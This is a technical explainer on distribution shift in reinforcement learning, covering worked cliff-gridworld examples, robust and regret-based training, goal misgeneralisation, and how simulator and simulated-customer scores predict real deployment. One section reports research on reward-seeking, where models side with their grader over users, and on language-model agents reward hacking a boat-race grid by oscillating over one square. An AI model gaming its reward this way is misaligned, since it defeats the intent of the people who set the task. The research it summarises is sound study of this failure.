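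The dog's observation doesn't include whether it has just pressed the button, so the same reading can be genuine or false. Ashton suggests that the Q-network went wrong because it learns from a stored mixture of past steps. Averaged over genuine and false readings, "high" still looks better than "low", which makes pressing look better than waiting. The experiment didn't test this explanation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure is causal, because the barometer predicts the weather only if nobody touches it.

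### How to tell the failures apart

Three checks help separate the possible faults. Engineers can retrain the agent in the deployment environment with the same reward function. To audit the reward, they can score recorded deployment runs with it and have people judge the same runs independently. They can also keep the training dynamics and test the original policy on levels where the intended goal and other goals it may have learned lead to different behavior, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place.

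| Check | Changed dynamics | Wrong reward | Misgeneralised goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain in deployment | Behaviour recovers | Bad behaviour usually persists | Behaviour recovers, sometimes only in part |
| Audit the reward | Low score, bad outcome | High score, bad outcome | Low score, bad outcome |
| Distinguishing levels, training dynamics | Agent pursues the intended goal | Agent pursues whatever earns the reward | Agent competently pursues the proxy |

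Retraining can rule out a wrong reward, but it does not distinguish changed dynamics from a misgeneralised goal, because new experience with a correct reward can repair both. Partial recovery is weak evidence for a misgeneralised goal. Brown and Young found that preferences learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. In the experiment with answer positions, further training on unbiased questions reversed the models' habit unevenly.

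The audit has to include events that never happened in training. In runs without slips, the edge route is best and the advantage reward ranks it first, so an auditor who looked only at those runs would find nothing wrong with the reward. A recording of one fall would show the problem, because the agent loses 100 and the advantage reward still gives it 0, the maximum score.

A low score on levels that distinguish between goals is not enough to show that an agent learned the wrong goal, because it may have lost its skill instead. An agent that bumps into walls has lost its skill, whereas the CoinRun agent crossed the level competently but went to the wrong place. The levels must also distinguish between the right pair of goals. Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't pursuing it, but a further test with a permeable wall was needed to show that the actor wasn't heading for the wall either.

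For the dog that presses the barometer, by contrast, the audit would find a correct reward, but retraining the same Q-network would probably produce the same habit. Engineers who see both results should check what the agent can observe. Here they could compare walks after genuine high readings with walks after the dog presses the button, and then add the dog's last action to the state.

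## Which training methods reduce the loss, and at what price?

Training on more than one version of the environment can give an agent information about slips that more training on a dry floor cannot. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the versions, robust decision processes maximise the return in the worst version, and minimax regret minimises the largest regret. On the cliff, robust decision processes and minimax regret protect the agent from a slippery floor, but the agent scores 2 points less in every episode without slips. Early stopping and shorter planning horizons limit how far an agent exploits an inaccurate simulator, but they add no information about slips.

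### Three objectives and two possible floors

Suppose engineers know that the floor either never slips (q = 0) or slips on 1% of rightward moves above the cliff (q = 0.01), but they don't know which. The agent cannot tell which floor it faces before it sets out.

| Route | Value, no slips | Value, q = 0.01 | Regret, no slips | Regret, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | −13 | −24.25 | 0 | about 9 |
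| Higher | −15 | −15.20 | 2 | about 0 |

**Domain randomisation** draws one of the two floors at random for each training episode. If a share p of the episodes is slippery, the edge route averages −13 − 11.25p and the higher route averages −15 − 0.20p. The two are equal at p = 2/11.05, or about 18%. Below that share, a perfectly trained agent still walks along the edge.

This is the right choice if the same share of deployments is slippery. But engineers often pick the training distribution for convenience, and it can affect which route the agent learns. If 10% of episodes have q = 0.01 and the rest have no slips, the agent learns the edge route. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the edge route averages about −18.5 and the higher route −15.1, so the agent learns the higher route.

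**Robust decision processes.** Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui set out this approach in 2005. Engineers specify a set of permitted dynamics, the *uncertainty set*, and an algorithm finds the policy with the highest value under the least favourable member of the set. It uses a Bellman equation with an extra minimum:

V(s) = max over actions of [min over permitted dynamics of (reward + γ × value of the next state)].

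On the cliff, the least favourable floor is always the slippery one. The algorithm can work backwards from the goal. On the last edge square above the cliff, a successful step right leaves one more step to the goal, for a total of −2. A fall earns −100 and returns the agent to the start, which is worth −15.2, for a total of −115.2. Stepping right is therefore worth 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−115.2) = −3.13, while going up to the higher row is worth −4.01, so the agent should step right. One square earlier, stepping right is worth −5.24 and going up is worth −5.03, so the agent should go up. From the start, the higher route is better because its worst-case value is −15.20, compared with −24.25 for the edge route.

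The minimum makes the calculation easy, but it lets the worst case differ from state to state. Suppose a drone flies 60 km out and 60 km back at an airspeed of 30 km/h, in a steady 10 km/h wind along its route. The trip takes 4.5 hours, 3 against the wind and 1.5 with it. A robust calculation that picks the worst wind separately at each point assumes a headwind both ways and gives 6 hours, so the drone would carry a larger battery than either wind direction requires.

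**Minimax regret.** The engineers measure a policy's regret on each floor, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that floor, and choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The edge route's largest regret is about 9 and the higher route's is 2, so they again choose the higher route. An agent that may choose at random can do slightly better by taking the edge 18% of the time, which gives an expected regret of about 1.64 on either floor. An adversary who picked floors to maximise the agent's regret would also make 18% of them slippery, because at that share both routes do equally well on average.

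### The price of caution

If only 5% of deployments are slippery, then on average an agent on the higher route gives up 1.9 points per episode to avoid a loss of 0.45. This lowers the average return, but the higher route can still be sensible when nobody knows how often deployments are slippery or when one bad deployment would be intolerable.

| Objective | What engineers must know in advance | Choice on the cliff |
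|---|---|---|
| Best average | The possible floors and how often each occurs | Edge if under 18% are slippery, otherwise higher |
| Best worst case | The possible floors | Higher |
| Smallest largest regret | The possible floors and the best achievable value on each | Higher, or a mixture with 18% edge |

All three methods depend on the list of possible floors. If the slipperiest floor on the list has a slip probability of 0.001, every method keeps the edge route, and the agent does as badly at q = 0.01 as one trained without slips. Worst-case training switches to the higher route once the list includes a slip probability above 0.0019. With a fixed route, minimax regret switches at about 0.00375, because the edge route's regret on the slippery floor must exceed the 2 points that the higher route loses on the dry one.

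Worst-case training can become useless if no policy can do well in one of the environments. If we add a third possible environment, in which a wall blocks the goal and every policy earns −200 before the time limit, the worst value becomes −200 for both routes. The objective then gives no reason to avoid the edge. Minimax regret is unaffected, because no policy could have done better in that environment, so the regret there is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that worst-case training can, for this reason, produce an agent with the wrong goal.

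Minimax regret has a similar weakness when some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the agent might also face one of two mazes that look identical but need opposite turns, and any policy has a regret of at least 10 in one of them. The regret of 9 on the cliff's edge no longer affects the maximum, so again the agent could learn either route.

### When the agent can see the difference

The agent gives up 2 units of return because it cannot see which floor it is on. If a sign at the start shows whether the floor is slippery, the agent can take the edge on dry days and the higher route on slippery days, with no regret on either. All three objectives allow this policy, and with exact training, domain randomisation finds it however rare the slippery days are.

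Training is rarely exact, though. If 1% of episodes are slippery, an agent that ignores the sign and always walks along the edge loses only 0.09 per episode on average, so an algorithm that stops within 0.1 of the best average could return this agent. An adversary that selects for high regret would keep presenting slippery floors, where the same agent loses 9 each time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the same problem for agents that may learn the wrong goal. They describe a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, in which "distinguishing" levels are rarer in training than in deployment. On these levels, an agent that pursues a proxy goal can do badly on the true goal. On all other levels, the best policies for the proxy are also best for the true goal.

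If an agent can see the level, and its maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then its deployment value is provably within ε of the best for any mixture of levels from the training space. This is mainly because some policy then has zero regret on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero and the agent loses at most ε on any level. When slips are hidden, the smallest possible maximum regret on the cliff is 1.64, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

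The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 15×15 grid. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels of this third kind usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while deployment levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

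Domain randomisation needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer, the agent still moved competently but pursued the proxy. The regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share, and in the corner maze all of them worked at 1%. The most capable version kept a list of high-regret levels, made random edits to them, and used a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return on each. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested.

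That version requires the best possible return on each level, which engineers rarely know because real tasks have no algorithm that supplies it. In practice, they can use the highest return any attempt has achieved on the level so far. In the key maze, an agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low and those levels appeared to have little regret. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than plain domain randomisation.

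Regret-based training also cannot replay a kind of level that never comes up. When training included no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The method also needs a correct reward, which is hardest to ensure on rare levels, where a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.

### How many environments are enough?

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on 5×5 grids, each with one goal square and one lava square. The grids had the same dynamics and reward and differed only in layout. Even agents that had mastered 1,000 training grids walked into lava on new ones. When they failed to reach the goal, they often ended in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time.

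Two additions reduced these accidents. One was to average the Q values of nine separately trained networks, so that one network's error mattered less. The other was a *blocker*, a classifier that learned from accidents in training and vetoed actions it rated as too dangerous. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with the blocker solved fewer new grids than ordinary agents did, possibly because the blocker vetoed too many safe moves.

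Averaging didn't help significantly in a simplified version of CoinRun, where Kenton and colleagues trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). They suspect that timing explains the difference from the grids, where the dangerous action comes one step before the accident. In CoinRun, an agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in the air.

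Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained on 10,000 similar grids generalised perfectly. A large training set isn't always enough, because the relevant situation may still be rare or absent in it. In the corner maze, domain randomisation drew new levels throughout training but still failed when too few of them had the cheese outside the corner. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of levels.

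Recent work on language models suggests that the kind of variety matters. Toshev (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, generated 458,752 tasks in which a model must use software tools to look up or change records in a database. Across 849 trained models of four sizes, variety in the tools and databases, which are roughly the agent's environment, became more valuable than extra tasks as the amount of data grew. More complex data also brought larger gains.

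Training with variety in one respect may not prepare an agent for changes in another. Wibowo and colleagues changed different parts of a gridworld while three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) were running. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed, and none was best throughout. None of the published studies they selected for comparison tested a change in the agent's observations or in how hardware executes its policy. An agent trained on a hundred levels of friction may therefore still fail if its camera is scratched. The tests on Taxi and Cliff Walking are similarly narrow, since domain randomisation helped there with noise that was present in training and absent in deployment.

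### What variety selects for

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many different environments to favour strategies that work in all of them, since a strategy that works in only one earns little reward overall. But the strategy "do whatever earns reward here" also works in all of them, so varied training favours it too.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common in a model. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

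The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts receive an average reward of 0.8 while the others receive 0.6. If training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward, the share in which the model thinks about its grader rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or 12.9%, even though nobody rewarded those thoughts directly.

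*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a simulation and then on small language models. In the simulation, traits that correlated with high reward became more common, those that correlated with low reward became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that never appeared could not spread, so the model's initial behavior matters as well as the reward.

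For a fixed number of training attempts, adding environments gives the model less practice at any trick that works in only one of them. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts and such a trick takes 500 attempts to learn. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 attempts and the model can learn every trick, but with 200, each gets only 50 and the model learns none. In both cases, all 10,000 attempts give the model practice at working out what the grader wants.

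*Physics of RL*, a separate post, presents a simple mathematical model of this as a competition between two approaches. Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Each approach improves in proportion to how often it is used, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more effective or improves faster. Adding environments speeds up whatever improvement carries over. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still take over, provided there were enough environments. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

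The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Reasoning about reward must give better results on average, and skill at it must carry over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model must be able to work out what the grader rewards, which excludes the agents on the cliff, and training must not penalize the extra reasoning. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to measure the main quantities.

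One reader of the post objected that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This seems right, so the argument supports general strategies as a group but doesn't show that reward-seeking will beat the harmless ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere might have an advantage because training reinforces it in more circumstances, or because regularisation favours simplicity.

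The direct evidence is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run by teaching each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Neither study compared more varied training with less varied training, so the prediction about variety remains untested.

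Minimax regret would not solve the problem if training produces an agent that seeks reward. Training measures success by reward, so when the reward is correct, this agent does as well on every training level as one that pursues the intended goal. An adversary searching for high regret therefore cannot find a level that separates them. Their behavior can differ only where the grader is absent or mistaken, and even there the reward-seeker may behave well, for example if it does what it thinks a good grader would want.

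This is a reason to test separately for reward-seeking in models that can reason about their graders, but only a weak reason to reduce variety in training, because an agent that never slips in training cannot learn that the edge is dangerous.

### Adapting after deployment

An agent can learn which floor it is on instead of preparing for every floor. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish generalisation, in which one policy has to cope with the changed conditions, from adaptation, in which the agent uses experience of those conditions. Adaptation doesn't require further training, because an agent with a memory can act differently after a slip while its weights stay the same.

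On the cliff, adapting within a single episode helps very little. An agent that starts on the edge and switches to the higher route after its first fall has an expected return of −23.39 at q = 0.01, compared with −24.25 if it never switches. Most of the loss comes from the first fall, which happens before the agent has learned anything.

Over many episodes on the same floor, a robust agent can lose more than an agent that walks the edge. On the slippery floor, the agent on the edge makes about 9.5 successful crossings on average before its first fall, gaining 2.2 points on each relative to the higher route. It then loses about 106 points in the fall, so its total regret is about 86, which doesn't grow after that. A robust agent on a dry floor loses 2 points in every episode, so after 43 episodes it has lost just as much, and its losses keep growing.

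The agent can also look for slips where they do little harm. On the higher row, a slip adds two steps and proves that the floor is slippery, because the agent never slips on the dry floor. Suppose the agent takes the higher route for its first 12 crossings and then switches to the edge only if it hasn't slipped. On the slippery floor, there is a 30% chance that it doesn't slip in those 120 moves and switches to the edge by mistake. In that case, it returns to the higher route after its first fall.

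| Strategy over 1,000 crossings | Total regret, no slips | Total regret, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the edge | 0 | about 9,050 |
| Always the higher route | 2,000 | about 0 |
| Edge until the first fall, then higher | 0 | about 86 |
| Higher for 12 crossings, then edge unless the agent has slipped | 24 | about 26 |

The last strategy is robust at first and adapts later, and its largest regret is by far the smallest. Training on both floors could produce it if the agent kept its memory between crossings and crossed the same floor many times in each training run. Ordinary domain randomisation changes the floor after every episode, so the agent gains nothing from remembering earlier crossings.

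These figures favour adaptation because there are only two possible floors and a slip is unmistakable. Real changes can be harder to detect. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After a change, it starts there 30% of the time, but its camera now shows a mirror image, so it still sees "left" in 70% of its starts. The agent can't detect the change from these first observations, although it could by moving.

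It also helps if the agent can recognise danger before an accident. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the value estimates of their five CoinRun agents could be used to decide when to call for human help. After training on 10 levels, disagreement between the agents improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. The benefit was smaller ten steps ahead, when a person would have more time to intervene, and smaller when the agents had trained on more levels.

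An agent can adapt only if it survives its mistakes. If a fall destroys the robot, a robot that starts on the edge of a slippery floor will last about ten crossings on average, and the 12-crossing test still leaves a 30% chance of moving to the edge by mistake. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 46 crossings on the higher route, which gives up 92 points if the floor is dry.

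## How well do simulator and test scores predict deployment for robots and language-model agents?

In the cliff example, we can calculate how each route will do on a slippery floor, but engineers who build real robots or customer-service agents have only scores from a simulator or a test. To learn how well these scores predict deployment, they have to run the same policies in both settings and compare the results. For robots, the best simulated tests now rank policies much as real trials do, though weaker ones can still give misleading results. For language-model agents, two studies have measured how scores shift when people replace simulated users, but not whether the shift changes which agent is best.

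### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of simulated and real performance in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They trained nine navigation agents to drive to a given point in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. They then scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles and ran all nine agents both in the scan and on a small wheeled robot in the room. Half of the 810 runs were on the robot, and those took about 40 hours.

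With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, all but one of the agents reached the goal almost every time in the simulator. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. (A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

Part of the cause was a difference in dynamics. A simulated agent that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Many simulators and game engines allow sliding because it makes movement smoother for human players. The agents learned to exploit it, and a flaw in the scoring rewarded them for it. Their efficiency score compared the distance travelled with the shortest possible path, but Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its two ends. A slide around a corner was therefore measured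 as a line through the wall, which made some paths measure shorter than the shortest possible one.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of motor noise. It was most predictive with no sliding and no noise. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.84, and the correlation for the efficiency score rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order by efficiency, down from 9. Each such pair is a value inversion, unless the order resulted from chance in the trials.

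The improved figures are probably a little too good, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room. The best setting also had no motor noise, which is odd because real motors are noisy. The researchers suspect their noise model was inaccurate, in which case modeling the noise badly was worse than leaving it out. The finding about sliding is easier to trust because it has an obvious mechanism. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), turned sliding off for this reason.

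Despite the misranking, the same agent had the highest simulated efficiency under both settings and was also the best of the nine on the real robot. An engineer who picked it would have had no regret, although its simulated lead under the original settings was only 0.01.

### How to measure misranking

*Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each score with its rank and then calculates the Pearson correlation. If no scores tie, and d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real ranks, then for N policies

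ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [N(N² − 1)].

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Rank correlation ignores how much two misranked policies differ in real performance. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which comes from the 2024 robot benchmark SIMPLER, accounts for this difference. A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or 0 if there is no such policy. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies.

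Neither measure detects a simulator that is too easy or too hard for every policy. To detect this, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, reports the *mean bias error*, the average simulated score minus the average real one. This is the average change in value with the sign reversed.

In a hypothetical example of how the measures differ, policies A, B and C succeed 90%, 50% and 45% of the time on a real robot, and three simulators give them different scores.

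| Simulated scores (A, B, C) | Mean bias | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Regret from picking the simulated winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 25% | −20 points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 45%, 50% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 50%, 90%, 45% | 0 | −0.32 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 40 points |

The last two simulators have equal rank correlations because each swaps one pair of policies that are adjacent in rank. But one swaps two policies that perform similarly, and the other swaps the best policy with a much worse one.

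Tuning raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowered MMRV from about 0.11 to 0.04, as calculated from the efficiency scores that Kadian and colleagues published.

Combining scores from several tasks can make a simulator seem to predict real performance better than it does. If one task is easy and another is hard, both in simulation and on the real robot, the combined scores will correlate even if the simulator reverses the ranking of the policies within each task. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and also uses MMRV to check the ranking within tasks.

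### Simulated tests of general-purpose robots

Most recent comparisons involve *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mainly from recordings of people operating real robots. Engineers use the simulator to compare finished policies, which selects for high simulated scores much less strongly than training a policy to maximise them. A simulator that ranks these policies well might therefore be less accurate for policies trained in it, which have had millions of attempts to exploit its errors.

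Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the simulated scenes in *PolaRiS* from short videos of real ones. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across six scenes, with a low of 0.81. On LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. When almost every policy scores near the top of the scale, as in Kadian and colleagues' first test, the scores can no longer be used to tell good policies from poor ones.

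Jain and colleagues got these good results only after briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the simulator could not rank the policies accurately. They also ran tests that combined real dynamics with simulated images, and concluded that the images caused most of the mismatch. Their tasks used rigid objects and a type of motor control that is fairly easy to simulate, so the simulated dynamics probably differed little from the real ones. Much of this evidence therefore concerns changed observations rather than changed dynamics.

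*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports even closer agreement for picking up objects, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against results from 752 real tasks. The agreement was less certain for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine matched tasks in three simulators and on a real robot. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

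| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

No simulator was best throughout. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking was uninformative when the appearance changed. Chance also affects these figures. Each real success rate comes from about 45 runs, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. With five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in the ranking lowers the rank correlation by 0.1.

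The policy with the highest simulated score also performed best in reality in 8 of the 11 comparisons. But always choosing π0.5, which performed best in reality for three of the four kinds of change, would have been right just as often without a simulator.

Light training on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20 demonstrations per task instead of 10, the simulator predicted less accurately which changes would do the most harm. Jain and colleagues also found that too much training on simulated data weakened the correlation. Both results fit the argument that optimising harder for a simulator makes its scores less informative, although these policies were imitating demonstrations, not maximising a reward.

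Engineers can also replace the physics simulator with a model that generates video. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a policy in generated video and in more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the versions accurately but greatly underestimated how often they succeeded. Jain and colleagues had less success with an open video model, whose errors during contact with objects led to an MMRV of 0.22.

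Generated video also allows tests that would be dangerous in reality. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. The method has limits, since episodes lasted only eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

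Some simulators have had much less validation. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real results for three policies on one task. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both, a match that picking the failing policy at random would produce one time in three.

### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a small grid for testing how agents cope with a changed environment. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The bridge is always in the same place during training, but is one square higher or lower in the test.

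They trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow (an extended deep Q-network) and A2C, for a million steps each. On the shifted grid, where a good agent scores about 40, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Falling into the lava early scores slightly below −50, and bumping into a wall for 100 steps scores −100, so the averages suggest both failures were common.

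Whether the dynamics changed depends on what the state includes. If it includes only the agent's position, the dynamics changed, because a step that was safe in training now leads into lava. But both agents could see the whole grid. If the state also includes the lava's position, the rules are the same and only the starting state is new, like a new destination in Taxi. On this view, the failure comes from poor coverage in training, since these agents trained with only one bridge, while a taxi trains with every destination.

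Leike and colleagues describe two ways an agent can avoid the lava. It can look at where the lava is and steer around it, or it can stay as far away as possible in case something has moved. The danger on the slippery cliff is hidden, so at the start the agent can only use the second approach.

### Language models on the same grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these grids to text characters and gave them to language models. They told the models which symbol was theirs and which four moves they could make, but not the goal or what the other symbols meant.

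In the lava world, where the maximum is about 40, the untrained models scored as follows.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

A successful episode scores about 40 and a failed one about −50 to −55. Qwen3-235B-Thinking therefore reached the goal in roughly half its episodes and GPT-5-mini in roughly a fifth.

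These scores do not measure a loss from changed dynamics, because the models had not trained on the original grid and so have no training value to compare with. GPT-5-mini's failures seem to have come from misreading the grid. In one episode, it miscounted the columns and moved up, believing it was below the gap beside the lava when it was still below the lava. Not knowing the goal may also have contributed. In another of the grids, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct what to do raised its score on the intended task from −9 to 22.

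Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models scored between −52 and −60 in the lava world. During training, training and validation rewards rose together at every model size. This shows the models could learn the task, but Çağatan and Zhao do not specify whether the validation episodes used a different bridge position. If the position was the same, the result does not show how the models would handle a shift.

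The same training did not fix the models' behavior in grids where the reward was wrong. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to earn about 22 points by moving back and forth over one square, while their score for completing laps stayed near 0.

The four untrained models are from 2025, and two of them are small, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The 48-point gap between the two Qwen3 models, which are the same size, suggests that better reasoning removes many of the errors. A current frontier model may well solve the grid. Solving it would show that the model can read a map and avoid visible lava, but not that it can cope with a change it cannot see.

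### Simulated customers

When a language-model agent serves customers, they are part of its environment, so the environment's dynamics include the probability of each possible next message from the customer, given the conversation so far and the agent's reply. Developers often test such agents with a second language model in the customer's role.

τ-bench is a widely used test of this kind. The agent helps simulated customers of a fictional airline or shop by looking up and changing records, and passes if the records are correct at the end. Two studies from 2026 kept the agent and the tasks but replaced the simulated customers with people.

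Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were the agent's success rates over five attempts with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), which average 50%. With human participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gap was larger at some levels. Success rose from 0% to 30.8% on the hardest tasks and fell from 60% to 39.0% on tasks at the 60% level. The absolute gap averaged 15.1 percentage points across the six levels.

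Task selection probably explains part of this gap. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, so some of the "0%" tasks were easier than they looked, which is the optimiser's curse in reverse. Task selection does not easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because the agent's average over all the shop tasks was higher than 60%. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

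The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. A single deployment value can therefore hide large differences between users. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the same agent's measured success rate depended on which model played the customer. It was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

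In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their details at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

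Zhou and colleagues also compared separate groups of people with one another and found a gap of 8.1 points, using a measure similar to Seshadri and colleagues'. For the 16 simulators they report in most detail, the gap between simulated and human customers ranged from 9.6 to 22.0 points. The best simulators therefore differed from people only slightly more than groups of people differed from each other, at least in how often the agent succeeded.

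The studies each compared simulated and human customers using a single agent, so they measure a change in value and cannot reveal an inversion. An invented example shows how one could arise. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time when a customer gives all the details at once and 40% of the time otherwise. Agent B, which is better at asking questions, succeeds 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. If 90% of simulated customers give all the details at once, A scores 85% and B 79%. If only half of real customers do, A scores 65% and B 75%.

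Training on simulated customers could make this worse. An agent that rarely meets an incomplete request gains little from learning to ask questions, just as an agent on a dry floor gains nothing from keeping away from the cliff. Neither study trained an agent, so neither tested whether this happens. Both also used simulated tools and databases and paid participants to play customers, so the gap could be larger or smaller for an agent that handles real bookings for real customers.

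### What carries over from the grids

The definitions apply here, with a policy's simulated and real success rates as estimates of its values in training and deployment. The proof that inversions are almost unavoidable covers environments with a limited number of states, so it does not apply to a robot with a camera. But the reversals among the navigation agents suggest that inversions are also common in practice.

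In the cliff example, a formula gives a route's value to two decimal places, but engineers have to estimate a real robot policy's value from trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, an estimate from 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. To detect a difference of 5 points between two such policies with reasonable confidence, engineers would need about 800 trials of each. At six minutes per trial, as in Kadian and colleagues' experiment, these 1,600 trials would take 160 hours.

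Engineers also don't know the deployment dynamics. On the cliff, the better route changes at a slip probability of 0.0019. To be 95% confident that a real floor is less slippery than this, an engineer would have to watch about 1,600 moves without a single slip. Without knowing the dynamics, engineers can't calculate the best possible policy. Comparing policies in real trials gives regret relative to the best one tested, and the true regret may be higher.

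Training also can't cover every situation these systems will meet. Taxi has 500 states, so an agent can practise in all the ones that matter, but a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, and two customer conversations are seldom identical. Engineers have to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to those in training. In the lava world, a shift of one square was enough to make both algorithms fail.
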